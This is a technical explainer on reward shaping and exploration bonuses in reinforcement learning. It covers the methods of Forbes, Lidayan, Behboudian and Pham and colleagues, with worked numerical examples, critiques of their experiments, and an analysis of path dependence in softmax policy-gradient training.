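Suppose that no bonus anywhere in the task is larger than b any more. The discounted bonuses of any policy then add up to between 0 and b/(1 − γ), so the policy that is best with the bonus loses at most b/(1 − γ) of task return. If the task has finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest gap between the best return and the return of the next-best fixed policy. Once b/(1 − γ) is below that gap, a policy that is best with the bonus must also be best for the task. (If several policies are equally good for the task, the bonus may still favour one of them.)

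With a count bonus, b is α divided by the smallest count. It goes to zero if the agent visits every state that could matter infinitely often. With α = 1, γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.1, the agent would have to visit each such state more than 1,000 times. If there are a million such states, that takes over a billion steps.

Training usually ends while some states still have a large bonus, so the final policy may make detours to them. Further training would correct this, because each detour reduces the bonus. But if the program resets the visit counts in every episode, as some do, the bonus never fades over training.

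Prediction errors may persist even with unlimited training. The standard example is a television that changes channels at random. No network can learn to predict the next picture, so an agent that watches keeps receiving a bonus. If the average bonus is 0.05 per step and γ is 0.99, watching forever has a discounted return of 5, so the agent gets a higher return by staying than by leaving for a goal worth 1. A count bonus has the same fault if each random picture counts as a new state.

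*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues put such a screen into a simulated maze and the agent kept watching it. It also mentions a programmer who had the same problem when training an agent to play Pokémon, where the noise came from the game's bushes. RND is less vulnerable because its target is a fixed function of the observation, which the network can in principle learn. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes RND agents that sought out danger in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, behavior known as "dancing with skulls".

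### Taking the bonus back

In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes and colleagues convert a bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policies. Let F_t be the bonus at step t of an episode with N steps, numbered 0 to N − 1. The agent receives every bonus as usual until the last step, when the program replaces the bonus with

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

The program has to divide by powers of γ because a later penalty is discounted more. After discounting, the penalty exactly cancels all the earlier bonuses. Together, the bonuses and the penalty form a potential-based term whose potential, until the episode ends, is minus the discounted sum of the bonuses still to come. The program doesn't need to compute this potential, since it only needs a running sum of the bonuses already given.

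Generalized reward matching, from the same paper, lets the designer choose when the program takes each bonus back. The shaping reward at step t is

F_t − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ F_i m_{t,i},

where the sum runs from i = 0 to t, and m_{t,i} is the share of the bonus from step i that the program takes back at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the program must not take a bonus back before paying it. If the program takes back every bonus in the step in which it pays it, no bonus is left. If it takes everything back in the last step, the result is the first method.

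Suppose an episode has four steps with bonuses of 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and γ is 0.9.

| Step | Uncorrected bonus | Repayment at the end | Repayment after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 1/0.9 = −0.61 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −3.10 | −1/0.9 = −1.11 |
| Discounted total | 2.62 | 0 | 0 |

The last bonus disappears in both corrected versions because there is no later step in which to take it back.

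Now consider the agent's choice at step 2 when the final shaping reward cancels the earlier bonuses. If the agent takes the action with a bonus of 1, its remaining shaping rewards are 1 and −3.10, with a discounted value of 1 − 0.9 × 3.10 = −1.79. If it takes an action without a bonus, they are 0 and −1.99, with a discounted value of −0.9 × 1.99 = −1.79. The remaining value depends only on the bonuses from the first two steps, whatever the agent does next, so shaping can't change which action is best.

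The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions in the episode. Bonuses based on counts or prediction errors meet this condition, but most empowerment bonuses, which reward states where the agent's future actions have a large effect, do not. A visit in one episode can reduce the bonuses in later episodes, but those bonuses also add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by saving unexplored states for later.

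Forbes and colleagues prove that generalized reward matching covers exactly the potential-based terms that preserve the optimal policies, so it doesn't relax the conditions for invariance. If each bonus is repaid after one step, for example, the potential is the latest bonus divided by γ, and it is zero at the start and end of the episode.

Both methods help the agent only until it learns that the bonuses will be cancelled later. An agent with accurate values would ignore them. Forbes and colleagues put the cancellation at the end of the episode partly because a long delay makes it harder for the agent to connect the cancellation with the bonuses.

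The delay has a drawback even in short episodes. If bonuses are positive, the last step always brings a large penalty, so the agent may at first learn to avoid the states where episodes end, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested versions that subtract a running average of the bonuses from each one. With an average of 0.8, the first three bonuses in the example become 0.2, −0.3 and 0.2, and the final penalty shrinks from 3.10 to 0.13.

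### A locked door and a cliff

Forbes and colleagues tested both methods in DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, which could last at most 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n was the number of visits to a position with or without the key. The counts restarted in every episode. The agents trained with PPO for 10 million steps in total across 16 parallel copies of the game.

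An agent can collect this bonus by turning on the spot. Suppose the goal is one step away and the agent is on its current tile for the nth time. Waiting one step reduces the return from the goal by 1 − γ and adds a bonus of α/(n + 1). With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agent should never wait, because it would lose 0.01 and gain at most 0.0025. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, it loses 0.005 by waiting but gains 0.01 the first time and 0.0067 the second, so the best policy under the bonus waits two steps before entering the goal.

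The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training. Agents with averages near 640 had not learned the task.

| Agent | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Uncorrected bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Repayment at the end | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Same, average subtracted | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
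| Repayment after ten steps | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Same, average subtracted | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Repayment after one step | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |
| Same, average subtracted | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

In the two settings where agents can benefit from waiting, they needed a bonus to learn the task within the training time, but the uncorrected bonus led them to take over 20 steps more than necessary. Offsetting each bonus ten steps later removed nearly all of these extra steps. It also shortened training. With α = 0.025, these agents converged after about 1.2 million steps, compared with 6.1 million for the uncorrected bonus.

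Cancelling the bonuses at the end of the episode has the same guarantee as cancelling each one after ten steps, but agents trained this way either failed or still took about 51 steps. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the long delay misled them too much. If each bonus is instead cancelled after one step, and two successive bonuses are both about F, the corrected reward is about −F(1 − γ)/γ. The agent therefore loses a little reward for every step it spends in an unfamiliar area, and gains only when it moves from a familiar area to a less familiar one.

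The paper reports the spread among the 16 copies of the game, which all trained one agent. This doesn't show how much the results would differ if Forbes and colleagues repeated the training. The large differences are probably real, but a single failure among three settings, such as the one with repayment after one step, could be bad luck.

The second test was a grid with a cliff along the bottom edge. The shortest safe route takes 13 steps and has a return of 88. Q-learning agents trained for 5,000 episodes, with 10 runs per method, and those given a bonus used RND. Agents without a bonus found the route after about 500 episodes. Agents with the uncorrected bonus took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar returns, and still ended with a longer route. The only agents that found the shortest route in every run were those without a bonus and the two kinds whose bonus was cancelled one step later.

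Forbes and colleagues call this a textbook example of the noisy television problem, but the grid had no noise. The bonus lasted because they set the predictor's learning rate to one millionth. They explain that a faster predictor might have driven the bonus to zero, which would have trivially preserved the optimal policy and defeated the purpose of the test. The experiment therefore shows what a bonus can do while still large, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary bonuses last that long. On a longer cliff, where they expected the bonus to be useful, agents without one were again among the best.

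### Correcting the bonus from value estimates

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, the 2025 method that changes a bonus only where it would reverse a preference, needs no repayment and no episodes. The agent keeps separate estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Let V_E be the task return it expects from the current state under its current policy, Q_E the task return it expects if it takes a particular action first, and V_I the total bonus it expects from the current state. For an action with bonus F that leads to state s′, the program computes

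Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F.

Ω is the combined value of the state, V_E + V_I, minus the combined value of the action, Q_E + F + γV_I(s′). If the action is worse for the task than the current policy (Q_E < V_E), the program adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, for a tiny positive ε. This lowers the bonus if it would make the action look at least as good as the policy. If the action is at least as good for the task as the policy, the program adds max(0, Ω), which raises the bonus if the action would otherwise look worse.

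Suppose a state has V_E = 1.0 and V_I = 0.5, and an action there has Q_E = 0.8, a bonus of 0.4, and a discounted future bonus of 0.45. The action's combined value is 1.65, which is more than the state's 1.5. The program lowers the bonus to just under 0.25, which makes the action slightly worse than following the policy. If the original bonus had been 0.2, the combined value would have been 1.45, and the program would have left it unchanged.

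If the agent mistakenly estimated Q_E as 1.1, the program would treat the action as an improvement and keep the whole bonus of 0.4. Before the agent has found any task reward, the true V_E and Q_E may be almost equal everywhere, so small estimation errors determine which bonuses the program cuts.

The proof also needs an assumption about the learner. Suppose a state has two actions that end the episode. The better one gives a reward of 1.0 and no bonus, and the worse one gives a reward of 0.8 plus a bonus of 0.5. An agent that always takes the worse action has V_E = 0.8 and V_I = 0.5. The program then raises the bonus of the better action by 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.3, which gives both actions a combined value of 1.3, so the agent has no reason to switch.

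Forbes and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that training ends only in stable policies. A policy is unstable if one action in one state can be replaced by another that is at least as good under the old policy and strictly better under the new one. In the example, once the agent takes the better action some of the time, V_E rises above 0.8 and the program starts to cut the bonus of the worse action. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent learner would discover this, but an agent that has stopped exploring may not. The incentive to switch can also be very small. A corrected action may be only ε worse than the policy, and their experiments set ε to 0.0000001. That difference is enough for the proof, but a noisy learner would hardly detect it.

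### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes and colleagues compared these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent has to explore many dangerous rooms and rarely scores. All agents learned by PPO with an RND bonus. Each version of the new method had 20 runs, as did the uncorrected bonus and a bonus that faded to zero on a schedule. Each version of repayment after one step had 10 runs, and each version of repayment at the end had one. They had chosen the one-step delay because it did best in single trial runs with different delays.

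The agent never scored a point when the bonuses were taken back at the end of the episode. Episodes could last 4,500 steps and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99, so taking back a bonus from the first step of the longest episode requires multiplying it by more than 10¹⁹. The researchers observed penalties of this size. The agent immediately learned to stand still and never explored. In DoorKey, where episodes last at most 640 steps and γ = 0.995, the same factor is at most about 25.

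Cancelling each bonus one step later avoids the explosion, but agents trained this way scored lower than agents with the uncorrected bonus. The difference was statistically significant both with the average subtracted (p = 0.009) and without (p = 0.031).

All three versions of the new method had higher average scores than the uncorrected bonus, though the paper plots the scores as curves and does not list final values. Only one version was significantly better than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, because a common adjustment for testing three versions would require a p-value below about 0.017. All three were clearly better than the scheduled fade (p < 0.0001).

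The best version phased in the correction, raising its weight from 0 to 1 over the training run because the value estimates are poor at the start. Its agents therefore had the full guarantee only at the end of training. Another version started with half the usual bonus and learned fastest, so the usual bonus was probably too large for this game. Bahrpeyma writes that the earlier corrections failed to outperform unshaped exploration, but the comparison included no agents without a bonus. It shows only that those corrections did worse than an uncorrected bonus.

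### When the state includes what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues object to repayment at the end for a different reason. What an agent learns in an episode is still useful afterwards, so a bonus that measures the value of information should not fall back to zero when the episode ends. They analyse exploration as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose state consists of the agent's physical state and everything it has observed so far. The agent starts with a probability for each task it might be facing and revises these probabilities as it learns.

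In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating earns 21 points. It loses 5 points if it walks to a nearby bush, which has a 10 per cent chance of having better food. If the caterpillar values the future enough, it should visit the bush, because it can stay if the food is better and return for good if it isn't. The best plan must therefore account for what the caterpillar will learn from the visit.

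A policy in such a problem is a complete learning algorithm, since it determines what to do after every possible history. Lidayan and colleagues define a potential φ over histories and add γφ(current history) − φ(previous history) to the reward. They prove that this form is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best learning algorithm stays the best.

They tested this in meta-learning, where one program trains another to learn well. The learner had 10 pulls on two slot machines, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but wasn't told which was which. Training was faster with a potential equal to the number of pulls on the first machine to pay out, and the trained learner still behaved optimally. When the researchers used the same number directly as a reward, the learner kept pulling the first machine that paid out, even if it was the worse one.

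Lidayan and colleagues prove only a weaker result for ordinary policies in the original task, which the example of the robot counting rooms illustrated. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, then for any ε > 0 there is a training step after which every policy that is optimal under shaping has a task return within ε of the optimum.

They demonstrated the result with 100 levers, one of which gave 10 points, using the number of different levers tried so far as the potential. With γ = 0.9 and k levers tried, pulling an old lever brings a shaping reward of 0.9k − k = −0.1k. Pulling a new one brings 0.9(k + 1) − k, which is 0.9 more, but lowers the shaping reward of every later pull by 0.1. These reductions have a discounted sum of 0.9. They are spread over the rest of training and apply whichever lever the agent pulls, so they don't make the new lever look worse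 than the others. Once the agent has tried every lever, each pull has the same shaping reward of −10, so the agent has no further incentive to explore.

Over 32 runs, agents with this potential tried more levers on average than agents without a bonus, and they learned to pull the right one every time. A bonus for variety in the last 10 pulls made agents alternate between the right lever and others indefinitely.

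This result does not automatically cover the ordinary count bonus. If the potential is the total bonus collected so far, each state contributes α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without bound as visits accumulate. By contrast, the number of different states visited is bounded if the task has finitely many states.

Even a constant potential can cause problems if policies differ in episode length. A final potential of 50 adds 50γᴺ to the return of an episode with N steps. With γ = 0.99, that is 45.2 points after 10 steps but only 18.3 after 100, so the agent gains by ending the episode early. A designer can avoid this by using minus the number of unvisited states as the potential, which has an upper limit of zero.

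The second test was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. Each step gives a reward of −1, and episodes last at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three shaping terms over 10 runs each, all based on the car's distance from the lowest point. Agents that received the distance directly as a reward learned to avoid the goal so they could collect more of that reward. Using the current distance as a potential preserved the optimal policy but did not speed up learning, possibly because the agent lost reward each time the car rolled back. Using a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far in training helped agents reach the goal sooner. Because the task itself favors short episodes, this test could not have revealed whether shaping added its own preference for them.

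A prediction-error bonus can rise and fall, so it doesn't meet the conditions directly. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting it into two potentials. The first is the error of a fixed model in each state, which attracts the agent to unusual states but cannot reward it for staying there. The second is the best accuracy a learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of test transitions. Watching a noisy television can't improve this accuracy forever, so the agent has no lasting reason to watch.

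To keep the agent exploring, they suggest occasionally replacing the fixed model and the test set between episodes. But accuracy can then start low and rise again with each new test set, so its increases no longer have to become tiny. The theorem about rising potentials would then apply only after the last replacement.

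## An arbitrary bonus faded to zero

Exploration bonuses shrink at a rate that depends on the agent's experience. A designer can instead schedule the guidance to fade to zero by a chosen point in training. After that point, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the guidance can take any form and can even be wrong. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers only the time after the fade.

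### Advice that leaves the reward alone

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, the paper that found the error in the learned advice potentials, also proposes a replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent keeps two tables. It learns ordinary action values Q by Sarsa from the task reward. It learns Φ as before from the negative of the expert's reward, so −Φ(s, a) is the total advice reward it expects after taking action a in state s. When the agent acts greedily, it takes the action with the highest value of

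Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, so the fade lasts C episodes.

In the earlier example of a state with two actions worth 1.0 and 0.8, the expert mistakenly offers 1 point for the worse one. Once both tables are accurate, the agent compares 1.0 with 0.8 + ξ and takes the worse action as long as ξ is above 0.2. That lasts 40 episodes if C is 50 and 4 episodes if C is 5. The entries in Q stay at 1.0 and 0.8 throughout, so the agent has nothing to unlearn when ξ drops below 0.2.

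While ξ stays constant, PIES differs little from paying the agent for following the advice. If both tables have the same learning rate, adding their update rules shows that each update moves Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a) towards

R + ξR† + γ[Q(s′, a′) − ξΦ(s′, a′)],

where R is the task reward and R† the advice reward. This is the Sarsa update for an agent whose reward includes ξR†. If the advice rewards riding in circles, a PIES agent with a high ξ will ride in circles too.

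Because PIES uses separate tables, an agent's combined values adjust as soon as ξ changes, while an agent with a single table keeps the old advice reward in its estimates until it relearns them. PIES agents still have some relearning to do, because Sarsa estimates the value of the policy the agent follows. If the advice leads to detours later in an episode, they lower the earlier entries in Q until the agent has stopped taking them and updated those entries.

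### A fade tuned to the advice

Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on the same tasks as the advice potentials. In the two-by-two grid, the agent found the optimal policy even when the expert rewarded moves away from the goal. Good advice sped up learning there only slightly, because ordinary Sarsa already learned the task in a few episodes. The gain was clearer in the 20-by-20 grid and in pole balancing, where PIES learned faster than both ordinary Sarsa and the corrected advice potential. The results are averages over 50 runs for the grids and 30 for pole balancing.

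They tested bad advice only in the small grid, where a discount factor of γ = 0.3 made the test mild. Stepping away from the goal and back forever is worth 1.10ξ, while entering the goal is worth 1, so once the tables are accurate, the advice reverses the agent's choice only while ξ is above 0.91. With γ = 0.99, the same loop would be worth about 50ξ, and the agent would prefer it until ξ fell to about 0.02.

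Even the advice that they counted as good contains such a trap. In the 20-by-20 grid, stepping right and left forever earns about 18 points more advice than the direct route, while the goal is worth 0.7 after discounting. With accurate advice tables, the loop looks better than the goal whenever ξ is above about 0.04, as it is for the first 97 episodes of a 100-episode fade. The agents still learned the task quickly, probably because their tables were far from accurate, as in the earlier experiments with this grid.

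The length of the fade differed between tests. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C and reported the one with the best learning curve.

| Task | Advice | Values of C tried | Best C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two grid | Bad | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 |
| Two-by-two grid | Good | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 50 |
| 20-by-20 grid | Good | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 |
| Pole balancing | Good | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 |

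In the small grid, the shortest fade on the list worked best for bad advice and the longest for good advice, as one would expect. But a user who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way. Testing every combination of four values for C and four for each of the two learning rates means training with 64 different settings, so the user would solve the task many times while looking for the best one.

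Behboudian and colleagues call PIES reliable "regardless of the quality of the advice". That is reasonable for the policy the agent eventually learns. Testing it for learning speed would require results for bad advice with C = 50 and good advice with C = 5, which they don't report. Without those results, a cautious user can at least choose C by how much misdirected training they can tolerate. Episodes in the small grid last at most 100 steps, so bad advice can misdirect the agent for up to 5,000 steps during a 50-episode fade and up to 500 during a five-episode one. The agent may still need time to recover after the fade ends.

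### The same schedule applied to a reward

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes PIES both as scaling the expected return of the shaping reward and as reducing the shaping rewards themselves. Only the first description fits the original method, which never changes the reward. In their experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues lowered the coefficient of the RND bonus, a change they call their own extension of the method. They lowered it at every training iteration instead of every episode because they trained many copies of the agent whose episodes differed greatly in length.

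In PIES, setting ξ to zero removes the advice from the agent's very next choice. With PPO, however, earlier bonuses have shaped the action probabilities of the network that the agent uses to choose. When the coefficient reaches zero, the agent stops receiving bonuses, but only further training can change those probabilities.

The coefficient reached zero exactly halfway through training. Forbes and colleagues report that the agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. The agents therefore did worst in the half of training in which the guarantee applied. They probably failed to recover in that half because rewards in this game are so rare that an agent without a bonus gets little feedback. Forbes and colleagues attribute the early success to the schedule, which happened to pass through better values than the usual coefficient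 on its way to zero.

### A bonus for resembling one's best episodes

Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, add a fading bonus to PPO that encourages the agent to repeat what it did in its most successful episodes. The program saves episodes that score in the top quarter of their batch and counts the actions in the ten best of them. Let P_good(a) be the share of action a in those episodes and P_curr(a) its share in the agent's recent play. The bonus for taking action a is

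b = β × λ × m × 2[P_good(a) − P_curr(a)]/[P_good(a) + P_curr(a)].

Here β sets the size of the bonus, and m is the average absolute reward per step in the current batch, but never less than a small minimum. The decay factor is λ = max(0, 1 − e/E), where e counts training epochs and E is the epoch at which the bonus reaches zero.

If an action makes up 30 per cent of the best episodes and 10 per cent of recent play, the last factor is 2 × 0.2/0.4 = 1. This factor always lies between −2 and 2, so the bonus always lies between −2βλm and 2βλm. With β = 0.5, the usual setting in the experiments, and m = 0.1, the bonus is at most 0.1 in size at the start and 0.05 halfway through the fade.

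In the main experiments, the action shares don't depend on the state. If the agent jumped often in its best episodes, it gets the same bonus for jumping everywhere, including places where jumping is fatal. The bonus also isn't potential-based, because a potential that depends only on the state can't reward one action over another that leads to the same next state.

Pham and colleagues calculate how much harm a constant bonus of this kind could do. A bonus of at most 0.1 per step changes the discounted return of any policy by at most 0.1/(1 − γ), or 10 units when γ = 0.99. The policy that is best under the bonus can lose twice that much task return, because the bonus may lower the return of one policy by 10 and raise that of another by 10. (The count bonuses discussed earlier were never negative, so the loss there was at most 10.)

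A limit of 20 units rules out very little here. If rewards are never negative, an agent that earns the average of 0.1 per step has a discounted return of about 10, so the limit is twice that return. The limit shrinks in proportion to λ and reaches zero only when the bonus does.

### Whether the fade makes a difference

Pham and colleagues compared a fading bonus with a constant one in several settings. The first row of the table gives median scores on ten Atari games as a percentage of human level. The second gives the average return over 100 steps in CAGE-2, a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network. Returns closer to zero are better. The third gives their measure of progress on 120 small artificial tasks in which they deliberately reversed the guidance and set β to 2.

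| Test | No bonus | Constant bonus | Fading bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Atari games, one seed | 152.6% | 154.9% | 156.6% |
| Network defence, three seeds | −15.31 | −15.66 | −15.26 |
| Small tasks with reversed guidance | 0.995 | −0.80 | 0.990 |

The difference of 1.7 points on Atari is uninformative, because the same fading bonus gave medians of 109 and 174 per cent with other random seeds. The results for single games are just as unstable. On Frostbite, the agent scored 582 per cent of human level with the fade and 219 per cent without it, but with a second seed it scored only 221 per cent with the fade. It is also uncertain whether the bonus itself helps. Over three seeds, the agents with the fading bonus averaged 146.6 per cent and those without a bonus 142.7 per cent, with differences of +4, −43 and +51 points for the individual seeds.

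One reason a constant bonus might do little harm on Atari is that it partly fades by itself. The bonus is zero when the agent's recent play has the same mix of actions as its best episodes, because P_good then equals P_curr. Pham and colleagues compared the two mixes halfway through training, using fresh episodes from saved agents, and found them almost identical in seven of the ten games.

In the artificial tasks, fading the bonus limited the harm from persistently wrong guidance. Agents with a constant bonus ended up far worse than agents without one, while those whose bonus faded over 40 updates almost caught up with the agents that had none. Such guidance is probably uncommon when it comes from the agent's own successes. In 475 of 500 random small tasks, the mix of actions in the best quarter of episodes pointed in a helpful direction. But a designer can't tell in advance whether a task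 is among the other 25.

Pham and colleagues tried to detect this during training. For each action, their program multiplies the bonus score by how much better the action turned out than expected under the task reward. It applies the bonus only while a running average of these products is positive. On the ten Atari games, agents with this gate averaged 160.1 per cent over three seeds and beat the agents without a bonus on two of them. In the network simulation, the gate made the results worse.

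The gate's estimate can also be wrong in a way that more data won't fix. Before each update, PPO usually rescales its estimates of how good each action was, and adding a bonus changes that scale. In exact calculations for 800 random tasks, the sign of the gate's statistic matched the sign of the bonus's true effect on the rescaled update only 50.4 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The gate therefore can't replace a fade when the quality of the guidance is unknown.

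### What the agent needs after the fade

Once the bonus is zero, the agent faces the original task, but it starts with the estimates and habits it has already learned. If the agent stores its values in a table, the guarantee that it will find the optimal policy comes from the learning method's convergence theorem. Sarsa, for example, converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, its random choices gradually become rare, and its learning rates fall neither too fast nor too slowly. These conditions all apply to learning after the fade, however long the fade lasted.

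Exploration has to continue because advice can keep an agent from learning the value of other actions. Suppose a PIES agent has followed bad advice and learned that the worse action is worth 0.8, while its estimate for the better action is still the initial 0. Lowering ξ to zero doesn't help, because the agent then compares 0.8 with 0 and still prefers the worse action. As with the outdated estimates left by a falling potential, only repeated random choices of the better action can correct its estimate.

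If an agent explores with probability 1/n on its nth visit to a state, exploration becomes rare, but the expected number of exploratory choices still grows without limit. A schedule that reaches zero after a fixed number of episodes allows only finitely many such choices, so the theorem no longer applies. Behboudian and colleagues' schedule for the two-by-two grid also ended at zero. This did no harm in such a small grid, but in a large task an agent could stop exploring before it had recovered from the advice.

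The learning rate must also stay large enough to correct old estimates. If the target stays fixed, each update with learning rate α removes a fraction α of the error in an entry. At a constant rate of 0.05, about 60 updates reduce the error to a twentieth of its original size. If the rate starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 10 per cent with every update, the rates add up to only 0.5, and about 60 per cent of the error remains however long training continues.

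Training runs are finite, so the agent also needs enough steps after the bonus has faded. In the artificial tasks with reversed guidance, agents whose bonus faded over 100 updates instead of 40 scored 0.93, while agents without a bonus scored 0.995. Pham and colleagues attribute such a gap to the limited training time left after a slow fade.

Pham and colleagues faded their Atari agents' bonus to zero over the whole run of 100 epochs, and the learning rate fell linearly over the same period. When the bonus was down to a tenth of its initial strength, the learning rate was too, and the remaining updates accounted for only 1 per cent of the learning rate summed over the run. The agents therefore did nearly all their learning with a bonus in place, and the guarantee took effect only as training stopped. This may be why the fade did not protect them from an excessive bonus. With β = 2, the median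 score in the one reported run was 99.5 per cent, compared with 152.6 per cent without a bonus.

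## Behaviour that remains after the reward has changed

When a fade ends, the agent trains on the task reward again, but its policy, value estimates, network and stored data all come from training with the shaping term. The final policy can therefore depend on rewards that no longer exist. This is path dependence, and it can arise in four ways:

- The policy has almost stopped taking the better action.
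- Old rewards survive in the value estimates or in the replay buffer.
- The neural network has become worse at learning.
- The agent never collected the data it needs to learn something better.

Each needs a different remedy. A new network, for example, helps if the old one learns badly, but it can't supply missing data.

### An action the policy has almost stopped taking

A softmax policy stores a number θ(a) for each action and takes action a with a probability π(a) proportional to e^θ(a). REINFORCE and PPO usually train policies of this kind when there are only a few actions. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the exact policy gradient update for a single decision:

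θ(a) ← θ(a) + ηπ(a)[r(a) − r̄],

where η is the step size, r(a) the reward for action a, and r̄ the average reward under the current policy. Because of the factor π(a), a rare action gets only a small update, however good it is.

Suppose there are two actions, and the policy takes the better one with probability p. If the better action is worth Δ more than the other, its reward is (1 − p)Δ above the average, and the other's is pΔ below it. Each update then raises θ for the better action by ηΔp(1 − p) and lowers θ for the other by the same amount. In the continuous-time approximation, p grows per update by

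2ηΔp²(1 − p)².

With η = 0.1 and Δ = 1, that is 0.0125 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0000002 at p = 0.001. Integrating gives the number of updates that p needs to return to one half:

[1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)]/(2ηΔ).

This comes to about 66 updates from p = 0.1, 540 from 0.01 and 5,060 from 0.001.

The fall in p follows the same formula. If a shaping term makes the worse action look better by 1 point, p takes 5,060 updates to fall from one half to 0.001, and another 5,060 to return once the term is gone. If the misleading advantage is 10 points, p falls just as far in 506 updates but still takes 5,060 to return. The policy depends only on the reward gap between the two actions, summed over all updates so far.

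This makes it possible to calculate the policy at the end of a fade. Suppose p starts at one half and the worse action has a bonus of 3 points, which falls linearly to zero over 1,000 updates. The gap in favour of the better action rises from −2 to 1 during the fade, and its sum is −500. When the bonus reaches zero, the agent takes the better action only about 1.1 per cent of the time, and p takes another 500 updates to return to one half. If the bonus started below 2 points, the sum would be positive, and the policy would favour the better action at the end of the fade.

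If a tabular Q-learning agent keeps exploring, the time it needs to correct a table entry depends on how wrong the entry is, not on how long the shaping lasted. In the earlier example of a stored value stuck at −4, the correction would take about 1,260 visits even if the shaping had lasted a million updates.

Learning from the exact gradient is also easier than real training, because the exact gradient uses the rewards of both actions even when the agent hardly ever takes one of them. A real agent must try the better action to learn about it. With p = 0.001, there is a 37 per cent chance that the agent will never take that action in 1,000 choices.

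Mei and colleagues prove that the exact update eventually reaches the optimal policy from any softmax starting point. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the expected loss after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action ever has. If c is 0.001, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, for the first million updates, so it doesn't give a designer a useful limit on how long recovery will take. The bound is very loose for two actions, since p needs only about 1,270 updates to return to one half at this step size.

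### When the second-best action has a head start

With three actions, a policy can improve while moving towards an action that isn't the best one. Mei and colleagues use rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy soon converges to the best action. If the best action instead starts at 0.01 and the second-best at 0.05, the policy moves to the second-best. Mei and Osband (2026) report in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that the policy then needs over 7,000 updates to escape.

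The average reward at the swapped starting point is 0.149, and both good actions earn well above that. But the second-best action is five times as likely as the best, so its first update is about 4.4 times as large. The policy soon takes it almost every time. Occasional bad choices keep the average slightly below 0.9, so the updates continue to make the second-best action more likely, while the best is chosen too rarely to gain much. A shaping term could create such a starting point just by making an acceptable action more likely early on.

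Mei and Osband multiply each action's contribution to the update by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is near zero for rare actions that do worse than average, which removes the cause of the delay in the three-action example. When they trained a network to classify handwritten digits by trial and error, the modified update recovered from bad starting policies faster than the ordinary one. However, they also construct another case in which a network that shares parameters between states can get stuck at a suboptimal policy.

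Their method doesn't help in the two-action example, which has no third action to filter out. The factor makes the update slightly smaller, so recovering from p = 0.001 still takes over 5,000 updates.

*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, a 2022 paper, reports that a cross-entropy update avoids the problem by training the policy to choose the action with the highest estimated value, as if that action were the correct label in a classification task. This removes the factor π(a), and p rises from 0.001 to one half in about 40 updates at a step size of 0.1. However, the value estimates must already rank the actions correctly, which they may not do after shaping.

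Designers can also keep p from falling so low by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its choices over several actions. If the bonus has a weight of 0.2 and the shaping term favours the worse action by 1 point, p levels off at about 0.0067. With the ordinary update, p can return from there in about 790 steps, however long the shaping lasted. But the agent will keep taking the worse action 0.67 per cent of the time under the task reward until the designer removes the entropy bonus as well.

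### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm in Müller and Kudenko's robot experiments, learns from a replay buffer, which in many programs holds every transition since the start of training. Suppose the weight on a shaping bonus falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first half of a run, and the program stores the total reward for each step. At the end of the run, half of the stored transitions have no bonus, and the other half have an average weight of 0.5. The agent is therefore still learning from rewards with an average shaping weight of 0.25, although the schedule reached zero halfway through the run.

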